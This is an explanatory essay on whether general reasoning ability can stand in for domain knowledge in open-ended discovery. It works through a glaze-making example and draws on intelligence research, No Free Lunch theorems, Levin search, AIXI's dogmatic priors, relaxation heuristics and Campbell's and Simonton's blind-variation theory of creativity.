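# Whether Raw Intelligence Can Substitute for Domain Understanding in Open-Ended Exploration

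## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Finding something new in a field takes some ability to reason (raw intelligence) and some familiarity with the field (domain understanding). The question is how far extra reasoning ability can make up for a lack of familiarity in open-ended exploration, where the goal isn't fixed in advance. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have all studied parts of this question, mostly under other names.

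A brilliant mathematician who has never seen a kiln and a competent potter who is no genius but has twenty years of firing experience both want to find a useful new pottery glaze. A glaze is a thin coat of glass that melts onto the clay. Its main ingredient, silica, melts at around 1,700 °C, but a stoneware kiln reaches perhaps 1,250 °C, so a recipe needs a flux, a substance that lowers the melting point. Because the potter knows this, she rules out many recipes without noticing, while the mathematician would have to consider them. But the mathematician might see a pattern in ten test tiles that the potter has missed for twenty years.

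The potter surely does better in the first week. Whether she is still ahead after a year depends on details the story leaves out: how many test tiles, if any, the mathematician may fire, how much chemistry he remembers from school, and whether "useful" means a harder surface for dinner plates or anything somebody might want. Much of the disagreement about the general question comes from people making different assumptions about these details.

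### Ability and knowledge

Raw intelligence means the general ability to infer, plan and search, considered apart from knowledge of any particular domain. The closest concept in psychology is fluid intelligence, which Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, describe as the ability to understand how the parts of an abstract problem relate and use those relations to solve it. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge a person accumulates through experience. Raymond Cattell published the distinction in 1943, but the idea seems to have been largely Donald Hebb's. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, concluded from the two men's letters that Cattell adopted and renamed Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B".

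One reason to distinguish fluid from crystallised ability is that fluid ability falls from young adulthood onwards, while crystallised ability holds steady or rises. They are not independent, though. According to investment theory, children use fluid ability to acquire crystallised ability, so much of what an adult knows depends on earlier fluid ability. This makes it hard to compare able people with informed people, because the able ones will often be informed too. Ghisletta and Lecerf also report a more basic objection to the distinction, which is that scores on fluid tests track a single general factor so closely that the separate label may add little, and that once that factor is accounted for, crystallised scores explain few of the remaining differences between people.

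Crystallised intelligence is too broad a notion to describe what the potter knows. Psychologists usually measure it with things like vocabulary, which a culture expects of everyone but which doesn't help with making a glaze. The current standard taxonomy of abilities therefore has a separate factor for specialised knowledge, which *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge* describes as knowledge that not all members of a society are expected to have. People acquire such knowledge in only a few domains, and according to *Knowledge Is Power for Medical Assistants*, its growth in one domain is unrelated, or even negatively related, to its growth in another. So a person can be clever and widely read but know nothing about glazes.

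Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, extends the same division from people to any system that solves problems. He uses "crystallised intelligence" for the performance a system can reach with very little thinking, by drawing on its stored knowledge, and "fluid intelligence" for the improvement on that baseline when the system uses its full capacity for thought. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, has both. A trained network quickly proposes plausible moves, and a search procedure then works through their consequences and finds better ones. To separate the two kinds of intelligence, Cotton-Barratt imagines a "naive genius" who would score about 300 on an IQ test but has only the knowledge available in the year 600. He contrasts it with a system that thinks about as well as today's best language models and has the library of a civilisation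 several centuries ahead of ours.

He concedes that the line is hard to draw cleanly, since people think with concepts they have learned. His definition has the same difficulty. If fluid intelligence is the gain over a baseline of knowledge, the gain depends on the baseline, and the same search procedure may achieve much more with a good store of concepts than with a poor one.

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) deals with this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* by defining intelligence as a rate, the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how different the tasks are from anything it has met. A prior is what a reasoner assumes, and how strongly, before seeing any evidence from the domain. If two systems start with similar priors and get a similar amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more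 intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training.

A reasoner also needs priors, because learning from data requires assumptions about the data. Chollet lists some that humans appear to be born with: that the world contains lasting objects, that some of these are agents with goals, that small quantities can be counted and that space has a geometry. Such assumptions are easy to mistake for general ability. People are close to optimal at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a flat map, but when psychologists asked for the longest route instead, they did worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules. The mathematician at the kiln has priors like these but lacks knowledge of glazes, and nobody can know "nothing" in any stronger sense.

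### What it is to understand a domain

Domain understanding is knowledge of what a domain contains, how its parts affect one another and what it rules out. It includes at least three kinds of knowledge, which an outsider might acquire at very different speeds. The first is facts, such as the melting point of silica. The second is a causal model. A potter who knows that a glaze cracks when it shrinks more than the clay as the pot cools, and that adding silica reduces the shrinkage, can predict how a change will affect a recipe she has never tried. The third is practised skill, such as dipping a pot so that the coat comes out at the right thickness. An outsider can learn the facts from a book in an afternoon and perhaps the causal model in a month, but skill comes mostly from practice.

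AI systems, too, can have a rule without being able to use it. *ExplorationBench* (2026) tests whether they can work out the hidden rules of two invented worlds, one of which is a small programming language with a partly false manual. In that world, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69.5% of a set of unseen tasks when it was given the complete, correct rules at the outset, and an average of 79.5% over three runs when it had to find the rules itself by writing programs and reading their output. The 69.5% figure comes from a single run, so the difference is only suggestive, and in the other world, a system of formal logic, supplying the rules produced better results than any system achieved by exploring. But across the ten systems tested on the programming language, a system that correctly stated all the rules a task required still solved that task only 73.4% of the time.

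All three sorts of understanding can supply constraints. A constraint is a fact about the world that rules out some of the candidates in a search, as the temperature of the kiln rules out pure silica. Constraints can also come from the problem itself, without anyone having to understand them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that the rules of Go made AlphaGo's search for new strategies tractable.

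A searcher may be able to find out what it does not know from feedback, which is the result of trying a candidate in the world or in a faithful simulator. Some feedback is much more informative than others: a potter can see colour, texture, cracks and whether the glaze ran on a fired tile, while a stallholder learns very little from a customer who walks past. Feedback can take a few milliseconds for a computer program or years for a trial on human patients.

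### Exploration without a fixed end

Exploration is open-ended when the goal, the space of possible solutions, or both are not settled in advance. A potter who wants a harder glaze for plates has a nearly closed search, since she knows what counts as success and roughly which ingredients she could use. If she only wants to find something worthwhile, her search is open-ended, and her best result may be a new kind of kiln.

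Researchers' definitions of "open-ended" emphasize different things. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) stresses that the searcher cannot list the hypotheses beforehand and has to construct them along the way. In the worlds that *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) calls "epistemically open", the searcher must also discover how to represent the problem, that is, which quantities and categories are worth having. Hughes and colleagues call a process open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. The products are novel if later ones keep getting harder to predict from what the observer knows today, and learnable if a longer record of past products makes later ones easier to predict. Television static fails this test because once the viewer has learned that it is random, there is nothing more to learn.

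Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a process might stay novel and learnable without anyone getting better at anything. They ask how much information about the environment a searcher needs to earn a given level of reward, and they call the environment open-ended if a searcher can keep earning rewards that require more and more information, in proportion to the time spent. A row of 1,024 levers with unknown payouts does not qualify, because ten bits are enough to identify any one lever and further information cannot improve the choice. This definition is the most useful of the four here because it ties progress to information about the world. It leaves open whether thought, prior knowledge or experiment is the most efficient way to get that information.

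### Substitutes and complements

Two things are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, as oil heating does for firewood. They are complements when having one makes the other more valuable. Suppose the mathematician scores 10 for ability and 0 for knowledge, and the potter scores 5 for each. If results depend on the sum of the scores, the two do equally well. If results depend on the product, the potter gets 25 and the mathematician gets 0, and another point of ability would add 5 to the potter's result but nothing to the mathematician's. The numbers are arbitrary and reality is unlikely to follow either formula, but anyone who expects the mathematician to catch up is assuming something closer to the sum.

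*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, borrows this way of thinking from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring pilots, and Amodei argues that we should likewise ask what else is scarce when intelligence is plentiful. His list includes data, the speed at which cells and machines operate, and the unpredictability of some systems. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Intelligence and data are complements over a month, but over twenty years intelligence can be used to gather more data, so any answer about substitution needs to specify a time limit.

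### Three versions of the question

There are three main ways to fill in the blanks in the story of the two glaze-makers, and each deserves a name.

In the *closed-room version*, the newcomer has neither knowledge of the domain nor access to it. The mathematician sits in an office with a description of what is wanted and may think for as long as he likes. In the *experimenter's version*, he still knows nothing about glazes, but he has the kiln and can learn by using it. The question becomes how many firings he needs and whether greater ability reduces that number. In the *generalist's version*, he knows a lot about other fields, such as physics and chemistry, but nothing about ceramics, and he may or may not have the kiln. Concepts from those fields might carry over, but they might also mislead him.

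*ExplorationBench* shows how much the choice matters by testing the same ten systems with and without feedback. In its invented language, a command to print 100 prints 127, because the machine silently scrambles every whole number. A system can't discover this by thinking about the manual, but it can by running a single test program. Without feedback, but with as many turns to think as the explorers had, the systems solved between 0.5% and 11.0% of the tasks. The best run with feedback solved 89.0%. Neither condition is a pure case, because all ten systems know a great deal about ordinary programming and the designers chose rules that conflict with it. Still, the two results give quite different impressions of what a strong reasoner can do in an unfamiliar domain.

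People who appear to contradict each other are often answering different versions of the question. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly argues that no intelligence, however great, could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Amodei thinks that more talent could speed up the major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. Kelly's thinker has the literature but no laboratory, and if it fails, a thinker without the literature would fail too. Amodei's AI knows biology and directs experiments, so it is closer to a brilliant insider than to a newcomer. Kelly also remarks that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider, an example Amodei shares. The two men do disagree about how far intelligence can reduce the number of experiments and the time they take, but that dispute is narrower and evidence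 could settle it.

Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have been moving into biology for thirty years. Amodei judges that they have been quite successful but have not had the transformative effect people first hoped for. This is weak evidence for or against the generalist's version, because most of them presumably learned a good deal of biology once they arrived.

Some broader views about where discoveries come from underlie all three versions. One is that general ability is what matters. In this view, knowledge is mostly the product of earlier thinking, so a strong enough reasoner can rebuild what it needs and then surpass people who started out knowing more.

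A rival view is that apparent individual brilliance comes largely from knowledge of techniques and concepts that many people developed over generations and no one person could rediscover in time to use. If so, clever people who lose this knowledge should do badly even at tasks that less gifted people who have it find routine.

The remaining view is that discovery depends on tests against reality, whatever the searcher knows. Evolution produced eyes and wings by generating variants without foresight and keeping those that survived. On this view, an ignorant searcher will eventually succeed given enough easy and reliable tests, and without them neither the mathematician nor the potter will get much further than what is already known.

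## How much search does domain knowledge save?

One way to measure the value of the potter's knowledge is to count the recipes it saves her from testing. Suppose a recipe consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a certain ingredient or whether to cool the kiln slowly. Only one combination works, and a failed trial reveals only that it failed. Real glazes are easier to find, but this simplified case shows how much knowledge helps a searcher who has nothing else to go on.

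Forty binary choices give 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A searcher who knows nothing needs about 2^39 trials on average, or 550 billion, to find the right one. Each bit of knowledge halves the number of remaining combinations. It might settle one choice (there must be a flux) or link two (choices 3 and 7 must match). Twenty bits cut the trillion combinations to about a million, and the average search to about 2^19 trials.

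| Knowledge at the start | Average number of trials | At a million trials a second | At one trial a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 billion | 6.4 days | 1.5 billion years |
| 20 bits | 524,288 | half a second | 1,435 years |
| 30 bits | 512 | half a millisecond | 1.4 years |

With no domain knowledge, a fast computer can finish the search in a week. A potter who fires one test a day has no hope of finishing it, even knowing half the answer. The potter needs about 30 bits of knowledge about the answer before the search fits comfortably into a working life.

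If there are n yes-or-no choices, and the searcher has k bits of knowledge and runs s trials a day, the average search takes about 2^(n−k−1)/s days. Doubling s has the same effect as adding 1 to k. A thousandfold advantage in speed is therefore worth about ten bits of knowledge, since 2^10 is 1,024, and a millionfold advantage is worth about twenty. Speed can substitute for knowledge here, but it has to double for each bit it replaces. Someone who learns ten facts worth one bit each in a morning can match a machine that is a thousand times faster but lacks those facts.

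Speed is also the only thing intelligence can contribute in this example, because each failed trial rules out one combination in a trillion and gives no information about the rest. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, call such problems needles in a haystack. With N candidates, even the most sophisticated method needs (N+1)/2 trials on average, the same as picking untried combinations at random. A more intelligent searcher can finish sooner only by running the trials faster, and thinking quickly doesn't shorten the time a kiln takes to heat.

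Reasoning helps more when the searcher's knowledge might be wrong, though it still depends on that knowledge. Suppose each of the 20 bits has an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is only 82%, and a searcher who treats them as certain will never find the answer in the other 18% of cases. A better reasoner tries the combinations in order of plausibility, starting with those that match all 20 bits, then those that contradict one, then those that contradict two. These 221 million combinations take less than four minutes to try at a million a second, and there is a 99.9% chance that the answer is among them.

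### No free lunch

The example leaves intelligence nothing to work on, so it may look rigged, but in one sense the same is true of all problems taken together. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) treats a problem as any assignment of values to a finite set of candidates, and a search method as a rule that uses the results so far to pick the next untried candidate. It proves that any two methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment, however one scores the values they find. On that average, a method that moves towards better results does no better than one that moves towards worse results or chooses at random.

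A case with three recipes is enough to see why. Call them A, B and C, in order of how much silica they contain, and suppose that each either works or doesn't. That makes eight possible worlds. Three searchers may fire two recipes each:

- The plodder always fires A and B.
- The reasoner assumes that similar recipes behave alike. She fires A, then its neighbour B if A works, or the more distant C if A fails.
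- The contrarian also starts with A, but fires C if A works and B if it fails.

| Recipes that work | Plodder finds | Reasoner finds | Contrarian finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Whether or not A works, four worlds remain. B and C each work in two of them, so the result for A doesn't help choose which recipe to fire next. The general proof rests on the same fact. If every world counts equally, every pattern of results for the untried candidates is equally common among the worlds that fit the results so far.

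The obvious reply is that real-world problems are not drawn evenly from all possible problems. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the objection that the set of all possible functions contains many "unnatural" ones that would never come up in practice. In fact, nearly all possible functions are unnatural. Everitt and colleagues note that almost every function is close to random, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than a complete list of its values. The theorem therefore averages mostly over near-random functions. If we remove the two worlds in the table where B behaves differently from both its neighbours, the reasoner finds seven working recipes in the remaining six worlds, the plodder six and the contrarian five.

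According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods perform equally over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the candidates of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. The 40-choice example meets this condition because moving the right combination elsewhere gives another problem of the same kind. Igel and Toussaint argue that the classes of problem people care about are unlikely to meet it.

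Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the world is uneven but thinks this establishes much less than people suppose. It means that some methods are better than others, but not which ones. For example, the contrarian should win in a world where good and bad recipes alternate. A method's expected performance is the sum, over all possible problems, of each problem's probability times how well the method does on it. The designer controls only how well the method does on each problem, and so needs to know something about the probabilities to choose well. Wolpert and Macready had already pointed out that structure the searcher does not know about cannot justify any particular choice.

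Choosing a method by its past success doesn't avoid this problem. Scientists usually prefer whichever method has predicted fresh data best. Wolpert compares this policy with choosing the method that has predicted worst, and finds that the two perform equally well on average across all possible worlds. He doesn't recommend choosing the worst predictor. He remarks that nobody disputes the assumption that favours the usual policy, although nobody has managed to state it formally.

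Wolpert's logic is right, but the theorem shows only that a searcher needs some prior knowledge, not that this must be knowledge of the domain. The reasoner in the table beat the plodder by assuming that similar things behave alike, which is as true of medicines and bridges as it is of glazes. If a few assumptions like this provided most of the benefit of prior knowledge, a clever newcomer who had them would be at little disadvantage.

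### Assuming as little as possible

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a search method that needs no knowledge of the domain, only a quick way to check a proposed answer. It runs every computer program in parallel, gives each L-bit program roughly 2^(−L) of the available time, and checks whatever each program prints. If some L-bit program can produce a correct answer and have it checked in time t, the search finishes in time on the order of 2^L × t.

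For a fixed type of problem, Levin's search is in one sense as good as any method can be, because the factor 2^L doesn't grow with the size of the individual problems. It is therefore never slower than the best program by more than a constant multiple. But that constant can be very large. If a 20-bit program solves the problem in one second, the search takes around 12 days. If the shortest program that solves it in a second is 100 bits long, which is about a dozen typed characters, the search takes 4 × 10^22 years. Someone who already knew 80 of those bits, perhaps from a library of useful routines, would need only 12 days. As with the recipe, each bit known in advance halves the search.

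On the 40-choice problem, Levin's method does well if the right combination follows a pattern, such as alternating yes and no, because a very short program can print that combination. If the combination has no pattern, the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the combination itself, so the method saves no search.

Ray Solomonoff had applied a similar idea to prediction in the 1960s. Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, receives random coin flips as its program. Some outputs are much more likely than others, because the flips are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one. Solomonoff's prior assigns each sequence of observations the probability that the computer's output begins with it. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the formal definition: M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the minimal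 programs p whose output starts with x. Simple patterns get most of the weight, but every computable pattern gets some.

If a program can express a rival prior, such as an expert's detailed theory of a domain, then this prior, M, gives every sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the rival gives it, where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The expert may begin with a large advantage, but her total advantage in bits, over any amount of data, is at most the length of her theory. A newcomer with unlimited computing power and enough observations can therefore eventually keep pace with her. No actual computer can calculate M, so this result depends on the unlimited computing power.

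Search is harder than prediction, though. Everitt and colleagues asked how well a searcher could do if the problem itself came from Solomonoff's prior. They found that some methods do beat others, but the expected number of trials still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. The cause is needle-in-a-haystack problems, which are easy to describe but hard to solve. Describing the 40-choice problem requires only stating that a single combination works and giving its 40 bits. Describing a patternless problem, in which any of the combinations might or might not work, takes about a trillion bits. A preference for simplicity therefore makes patternless problems very unlikely, but not needle-in-a-haystack problems. Everitt and colleagues caution against too much pessimism, because the constant of proportionality could be as small as 2^(−100), and two methods might still differ enormously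 in practice.

Another difficulty is that "simple" means "short in some programming language", and somebody has to choose the language. The choice hardly matters in prediction, because switching from one universal language to another changes program lengths, and therefore the bound on the number of errors, by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that nothing similar holds for an agent that has to act.

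Their subject was AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had designed earlier. AIXI assigns a Solomonoff-style prior to every computable environment and then, with unlimited computation, picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It is about as close as theory gets to pure intelligence without domain knowledge. Leike and Hutter found universal computers that make it useless. One of them produces what they call a dogmatic prior. It works like this:

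1. Choose any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing".
2. Construct an environment that looks perfectly normal while the agent follows the rule, but pays zero reward for ever after the first departure from it.
3. Give this environment a large share of the prior and scale down the share of everything else by a small factor e.

While the agent obeys the rule, its observations fit the trap and the normal world equally well, so they never lower its belief in the trap. If it disobeys, its expected reward is below e, because rewards never exceed 1 and only a fraction e/(1+e) of its belief lies outside the trap. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects a reward above e from obeying. Leike and Hutter give the example of a rule that predicts every third symbol of a binary sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior follows the rule and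 scores a third, while random guessing would score a half.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require that the chosen machine can imitate some standard machine using a short program, but we would then have to choose the standard machine. A small difference between machines is also enough to cause the problem. With e at one in a thousand, a program written for a sensible machine needs only ten extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

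A better objection is that an agent could discover its mistake by trying something else, and Leike and Hutter's diagnosis supports it. An agent that cares more about rewards now than rewards later begins to exploit what it believes before it has explored enough, so it keeps its initial biases. Some agents with an added drive to explore do eventually perform well on average, whatever the machine, but they must sometimes take actions that they expect to be extremely harmful or dangerous. That may be acceptable for a mathematician with a box of test tiles, but not for a driver. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because an agent that starts with a good deal of knowledge about the Earth will do better on the Earth.

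Levin's search avoids the dogmatic trap because it gives every program some time, and so eventually tries each one. But its speed still depends on the language in which the programs are written. If the language suits the domain badly, the program that solves the problem may be 30 bits longer than it would be in a better language, and the search will take about a billion times longer. A language in which solutions to a domain's problems are short already contains much of what there is to know about that domain. These general methods can therefore succeed eventually without domain knowledge, but each missing bit doubles the search time.

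### When the problem comes apart

The search is far shorter if the searcher can solve part of the problem at a time. Suppose the 40 choices fall into eight groups of five, and the searcher can test each group separately. Each group has 2^5 = 32 possible settings, so the search takes at most 8 × 32 = 256 trials, and 132 on average. At one trial a day, the average search takes four or five months, compared with 1,435 years for a searcher who has 20 bits of knowledge but can't split the problem. Splitting the problem reduces the maximum number of trials from 2^40 to 2^8, so it saves as much search as about 32 bits of knowledge.

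Coarser divisions save less, but still a great deal. Four groups of ten need at most 4,096 trials, and two groups of twenty need about 2.1 million. The number of trials grows exponentially with the size of the largest group but only in proportion to the number of groups, so a searcher gains far more by splitting one large group than by running each trial faster.

Part of this structure has to exist in the problem itself. The groups must be independent, and it must be possible to tell from a trial whether one group is right even when the others are wrong. Glazes allow this to some extent, since a potter can judge whether a tile has melted properly regardless of its colour. If a problem doesn't provide this feedback, no amount of thought will create it.

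The other part is knowing which choices belong together. There are about 2^89 ways to divide 40 choices into eight groups of five, so if all of them were equally likely, specifying the grouping would take about 89 bits, more than twice as many as specifying the answer. But groupings in real domains are rarely arbitrary, and a short sentence can describe one. "The ingredients decide the melting point and the cooling decides the texture" is only roughly true, but reading it can save a newcomer centuries of firing. If he can see which groups are right, he can also work out the grouping by changing one choice at a time and watching which group stops working. With eight groups of five, this takes fewer than 600 trials on average, even if he starts with no idea which choice belongs where.

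This is the first point where a strong reasoner has a real advantage over a fast one. A searcher that tries combinations at random gets no benefit from the groups, however clearly the feedback shows them. To benefit, it has to notice that the problem divides and change its method to suit.

### Heuristics from constraints

Few problems divide that neatly. In most, the parts interfere with one another, and experienced people use heuristics, which are rough methods for judging which options look promising. In *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1983) described a way to derive heuristics mechanically from the rules of a problem rather than from experience.

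Pearl's main example is the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one empty cell until they are in the right order. A program that searches for the shortest solution needs some estimate of how far a position is from the goal. Programmers had long used two: the number of tiles out of place, and the total number of horizontal and vertical steps between the tiles and their proper cells. In one position Pearl discusses, the three possible moves lead to totals of 2, 4 and 4, so the program explores the first move before the others.

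Pearl shows that both estimates come from deleting parts of a rule. The rule is that a tile may move to a cell that is adjacent and empty. If we delete both conditions, the player can move any tile straight to where it belongs, and the number of moves required is the number of misplaced tiles. If we delete only the condition that the cell is empty, tiles can slide over each other, and the number of moves required is the sum of the distances. These easier puzzles are called relaxed problems. Every solution to the original puzzle is also legal in the relaxed version, so the relaxed version's shortest solution is never longer, and the estimate is never too high. A*, a standard search algorithm, needs this property to guarantee a shortest solution.

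The remaining option is to keep the condition that the cell is empty and delete the condition that it is adjacent, so that tiles can jump into the gap from anywhere on the board. This gives a third estimate, slightly better than counting misplaced tiles. Specialists did not publish it until 1979, eleven years after A* first appeared, though anyone who had gone through the deletions systematically would have found it in minutes. The example is small, but in it a general procedure applied to a list of rules produces an estimate that specialists had missed despite years of familiarity with the puzzle.

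Pearl notes that removing a constraint doesn't always make a problem easier. If tiles could also jump diagonally over one another, the search might get harder because there would be more moves to consider at every step. He also cites a proof by Valtorta that if a program solves the relaxed problems by blind search, the total work is greater than if it had searched the original problem blindly. A relaxed problem is therefore useful only if it is easy to solve, usually because it splits into parts that can be solved independently. In the sliding puzzle with the "empty" condition removed, each tile can move to its goal position without regard to the others, so the time required grows only as the fourth power of the board's width, while the time for the original puzzle grows exponentially. The reasoner has to recognise that a relaxed problem is easy before trying to solve it, and Pearl left open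 how well a program could do that in general.

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people plan largely by relaxation, which means solving a simpler version of the problem that ignores some constraints. This lets them take on unfamiliar jobs without generating complete plans at random and discarding the bad ones. Someone with a full diary who needs to go shopping first looks for a free hour and ignores everything else, including the choice of shop, since there are plenty. They then consider the need to get frozen food home, which may move the trip towards the evening. The same procedure produces heuristics for any problem with a list of constraints, so a general reasoner doesn't need to start with heuristics for each domain.

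Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, it helps a person who is short of time to find a free slot first, whether they are planning a holiday, a meeting or a visit to the cinema. If he's right, domain knowledge is worth more than its use in any single task suggests, because the same few constraints recur across tasks and a newcomer has to learn them only once.

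*Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* explains why this saves so much search. A constraint usually involves only a few of the choices. Whether a traveller reaches the airport on time depends on when she arrives and when the flight leaves, not on whether she packed a toothbrush. If she deals with the few hardest constraints first, she has only a few choices to search through at a time, much as with the groups of five. But she has to know which constraints are hard, or "taut" in the paper's terms, and which are "slack" and can safely wait. If she treats the flight as a detail and turns up at the airport on 22 December expecting a cheap seat, she has listed the right constraints but misjudged their order.

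Even if the potter gave the mathematician everything she could write down, she would still know better which constraint usually ruins a new recipe. He would know that the glaze has to melt by 1,250 °C, that it mustn't shrink more than the clay and that it mustn't run off the pot. He could do a great deal with these constraints, and possibly find combinations she had never thought of, but he would not know which one to worry about most. Leon Lang raises a related worry in a comment on Wentworth's post, that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction unless one already has a good way of dividing problems into parts. Lang also suspects that trial and error returns when the planner solves the smaller problems. Wentworth answers that trial and error is fine for small problems, and that the hard work lies in making them small. The arithmetic of the 40 choices supports him on that, but it doesn't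 address how to divide the problem.

For unfamiliar territory, Wentworth recommends proposing crude solutions and studying how they fail. To put an object into orbit without a big rocket, one might lift it with a weather balloon or throw it off an enormously tall tower. Either way it gets to space but falls straight back down. This shows that the main difficulty is sideways speed, not height, so the search can be narrowed to ways of gaining speed. Nobody has to build the tower to learn this, but only because anyone who knows some physics can predict the result. Here, a generalist's knowledge of physics substitutes for knowledge of rockets. The mathematician can propose crude glazes just as easily, but if he knows no chemistry, he will have to fire them in a kiln to find out how they fail.

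## Does evolution show that search can succeed without understanding?

A mathematician who fires crude glazes to see how they fail is searching roughly as evolution does. Evolution produced eyes without understanding optics, which seems to prove that a search can succeed without domain understanding. Some writers go further and argue that all understanding comes from this kind of process.

### Campbell's argument

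In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every gain in knowledge rests on blind variation and selective retention. Blind variation means generating candidates without knowing in advance which are likelier to succeed. Selective retention means keeping the candidates that pass a test and building on them.

Campbell argued that to learn something new, a searcher has to go beyond what it already knows. It then cannot know in advance which attempt will work, so it has to try several and keep the good ones. Campbell described this as "fumbling in the dark", and Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, quotes his conclusion that the process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge".

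People rarely search blindly, but Campbell argues that their informed guesses use the results of earlier blind trials. According to *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows a later paper of his, someone with a practical problem bases their expectations about what will work on remembered successes and failures. A potter whose glaze keeps cracking, for example, adds silica because she knows that it reduces shrinkage. She may have learned this from a teacher, who learned it from another teacher, but somebody first put extra silica in a glaze without knowing what it would do. Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on cybernetics and evolutionary philosophy, accordingly places the blindness in Campbell's framework "at the lowest level".

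Cziko is sympathetic to Campbell but finds some exceptions. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and file it where the lock leaves marks, so the lock shapes the key directly and nobody has to try many keys. Copying a program onto a second computer gives that computer new abilities without trial and error. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how to adjust each connection to reduce the error. Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every mechanism that fits one thing to another works by blind trial today. But copying only passes on knowledge that already exists, and any mechanism that can create new knowledge must, in his view, owe its own existence to earlier selection. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, make the more modest claim that variation and selection is the kind of explanation best suited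 to cases where one thing fits another.

Even if Campbell is right about the history, it doesn't settle whether a newcomer can do without domain understanding. His argument is about where knowledge originally came from, not how much work a newcomer must do to get it again. A potter who inherits a rule doesn't have to make the failed tiles that led to it, but a newcomer without the rule has to repeat those trials or find an easier way to the same result. The history doesn't favour knowledge over intelligence either, since evolution also produced the brain that the mathematician reasons with.

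### Blindness in numbers

Campbell never defined "blind" or "creative" precisely. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that this may be why people were still arguing about the theory half a century later. Simonton is a psychologist and the theory's most prolific defender. In its current form, which Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, sets out, every idea has three numbers between 0 and 1:

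- p is the idea's initial probability. An idea that comes to mind at once has a p of 1.
- u is its utility, or how well it turns out to meet the requirements.
- v is how much the person knew about that utility before testing the idea.

The idea's sightedness is s = p·u·v. Its creativity is c = (1−p)·u·(1−v), so a creative idea has to be original, useful and surprising.

Suppose the potter needs a flux for her glaze. She adds powdered limestone, as she always does, and it works. Another day she adds crushed eggshells with very little idea of what will happen, and they work too, because eggshell is mostly the same mineral.

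| Idea | p | u | v | Sightedness s | Creativity c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limestone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.009 |
| Eggshell | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.729 |

The two ideas are equally useful, but their scores for sightedness and creativity are reversed. An intermediate idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both measures, so a person can be partly guided and partly blind.

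Blindness in this sense depends only on v, so a search can be blind without being random. A potter who works through twenty cooling rates in order, from slowest to fastest, is searching blindly if she doesn't know which will work. A blind searcher can also have relevant knowledge. Simonton's example is James Watson, who used molecular models to work out how the four bases of DNA pair up inside the double helix. Earlier knowledge had reduced an enormous number of possible arrangements to four. Watson knew that one of them had to be right but not which one, so v was about 0.25 for each.

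The formulas imply that a highly creative idea can't be highly sighted. This follows from the definition of c, which contains the factor (1−v), so any advance knowledge lowers it. Simonton acknowledges this in his lecture slides, *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, where he compares the claim in part to the statement that all bachelors are unmarried. If one chemist hits on a new glaze by luck and another calculates beforehand that the same recipe will work, the lucky one scores higher. Someone who just wants durable plates has no reason to care about this difference, only about how many tiles each chemist had to fire.

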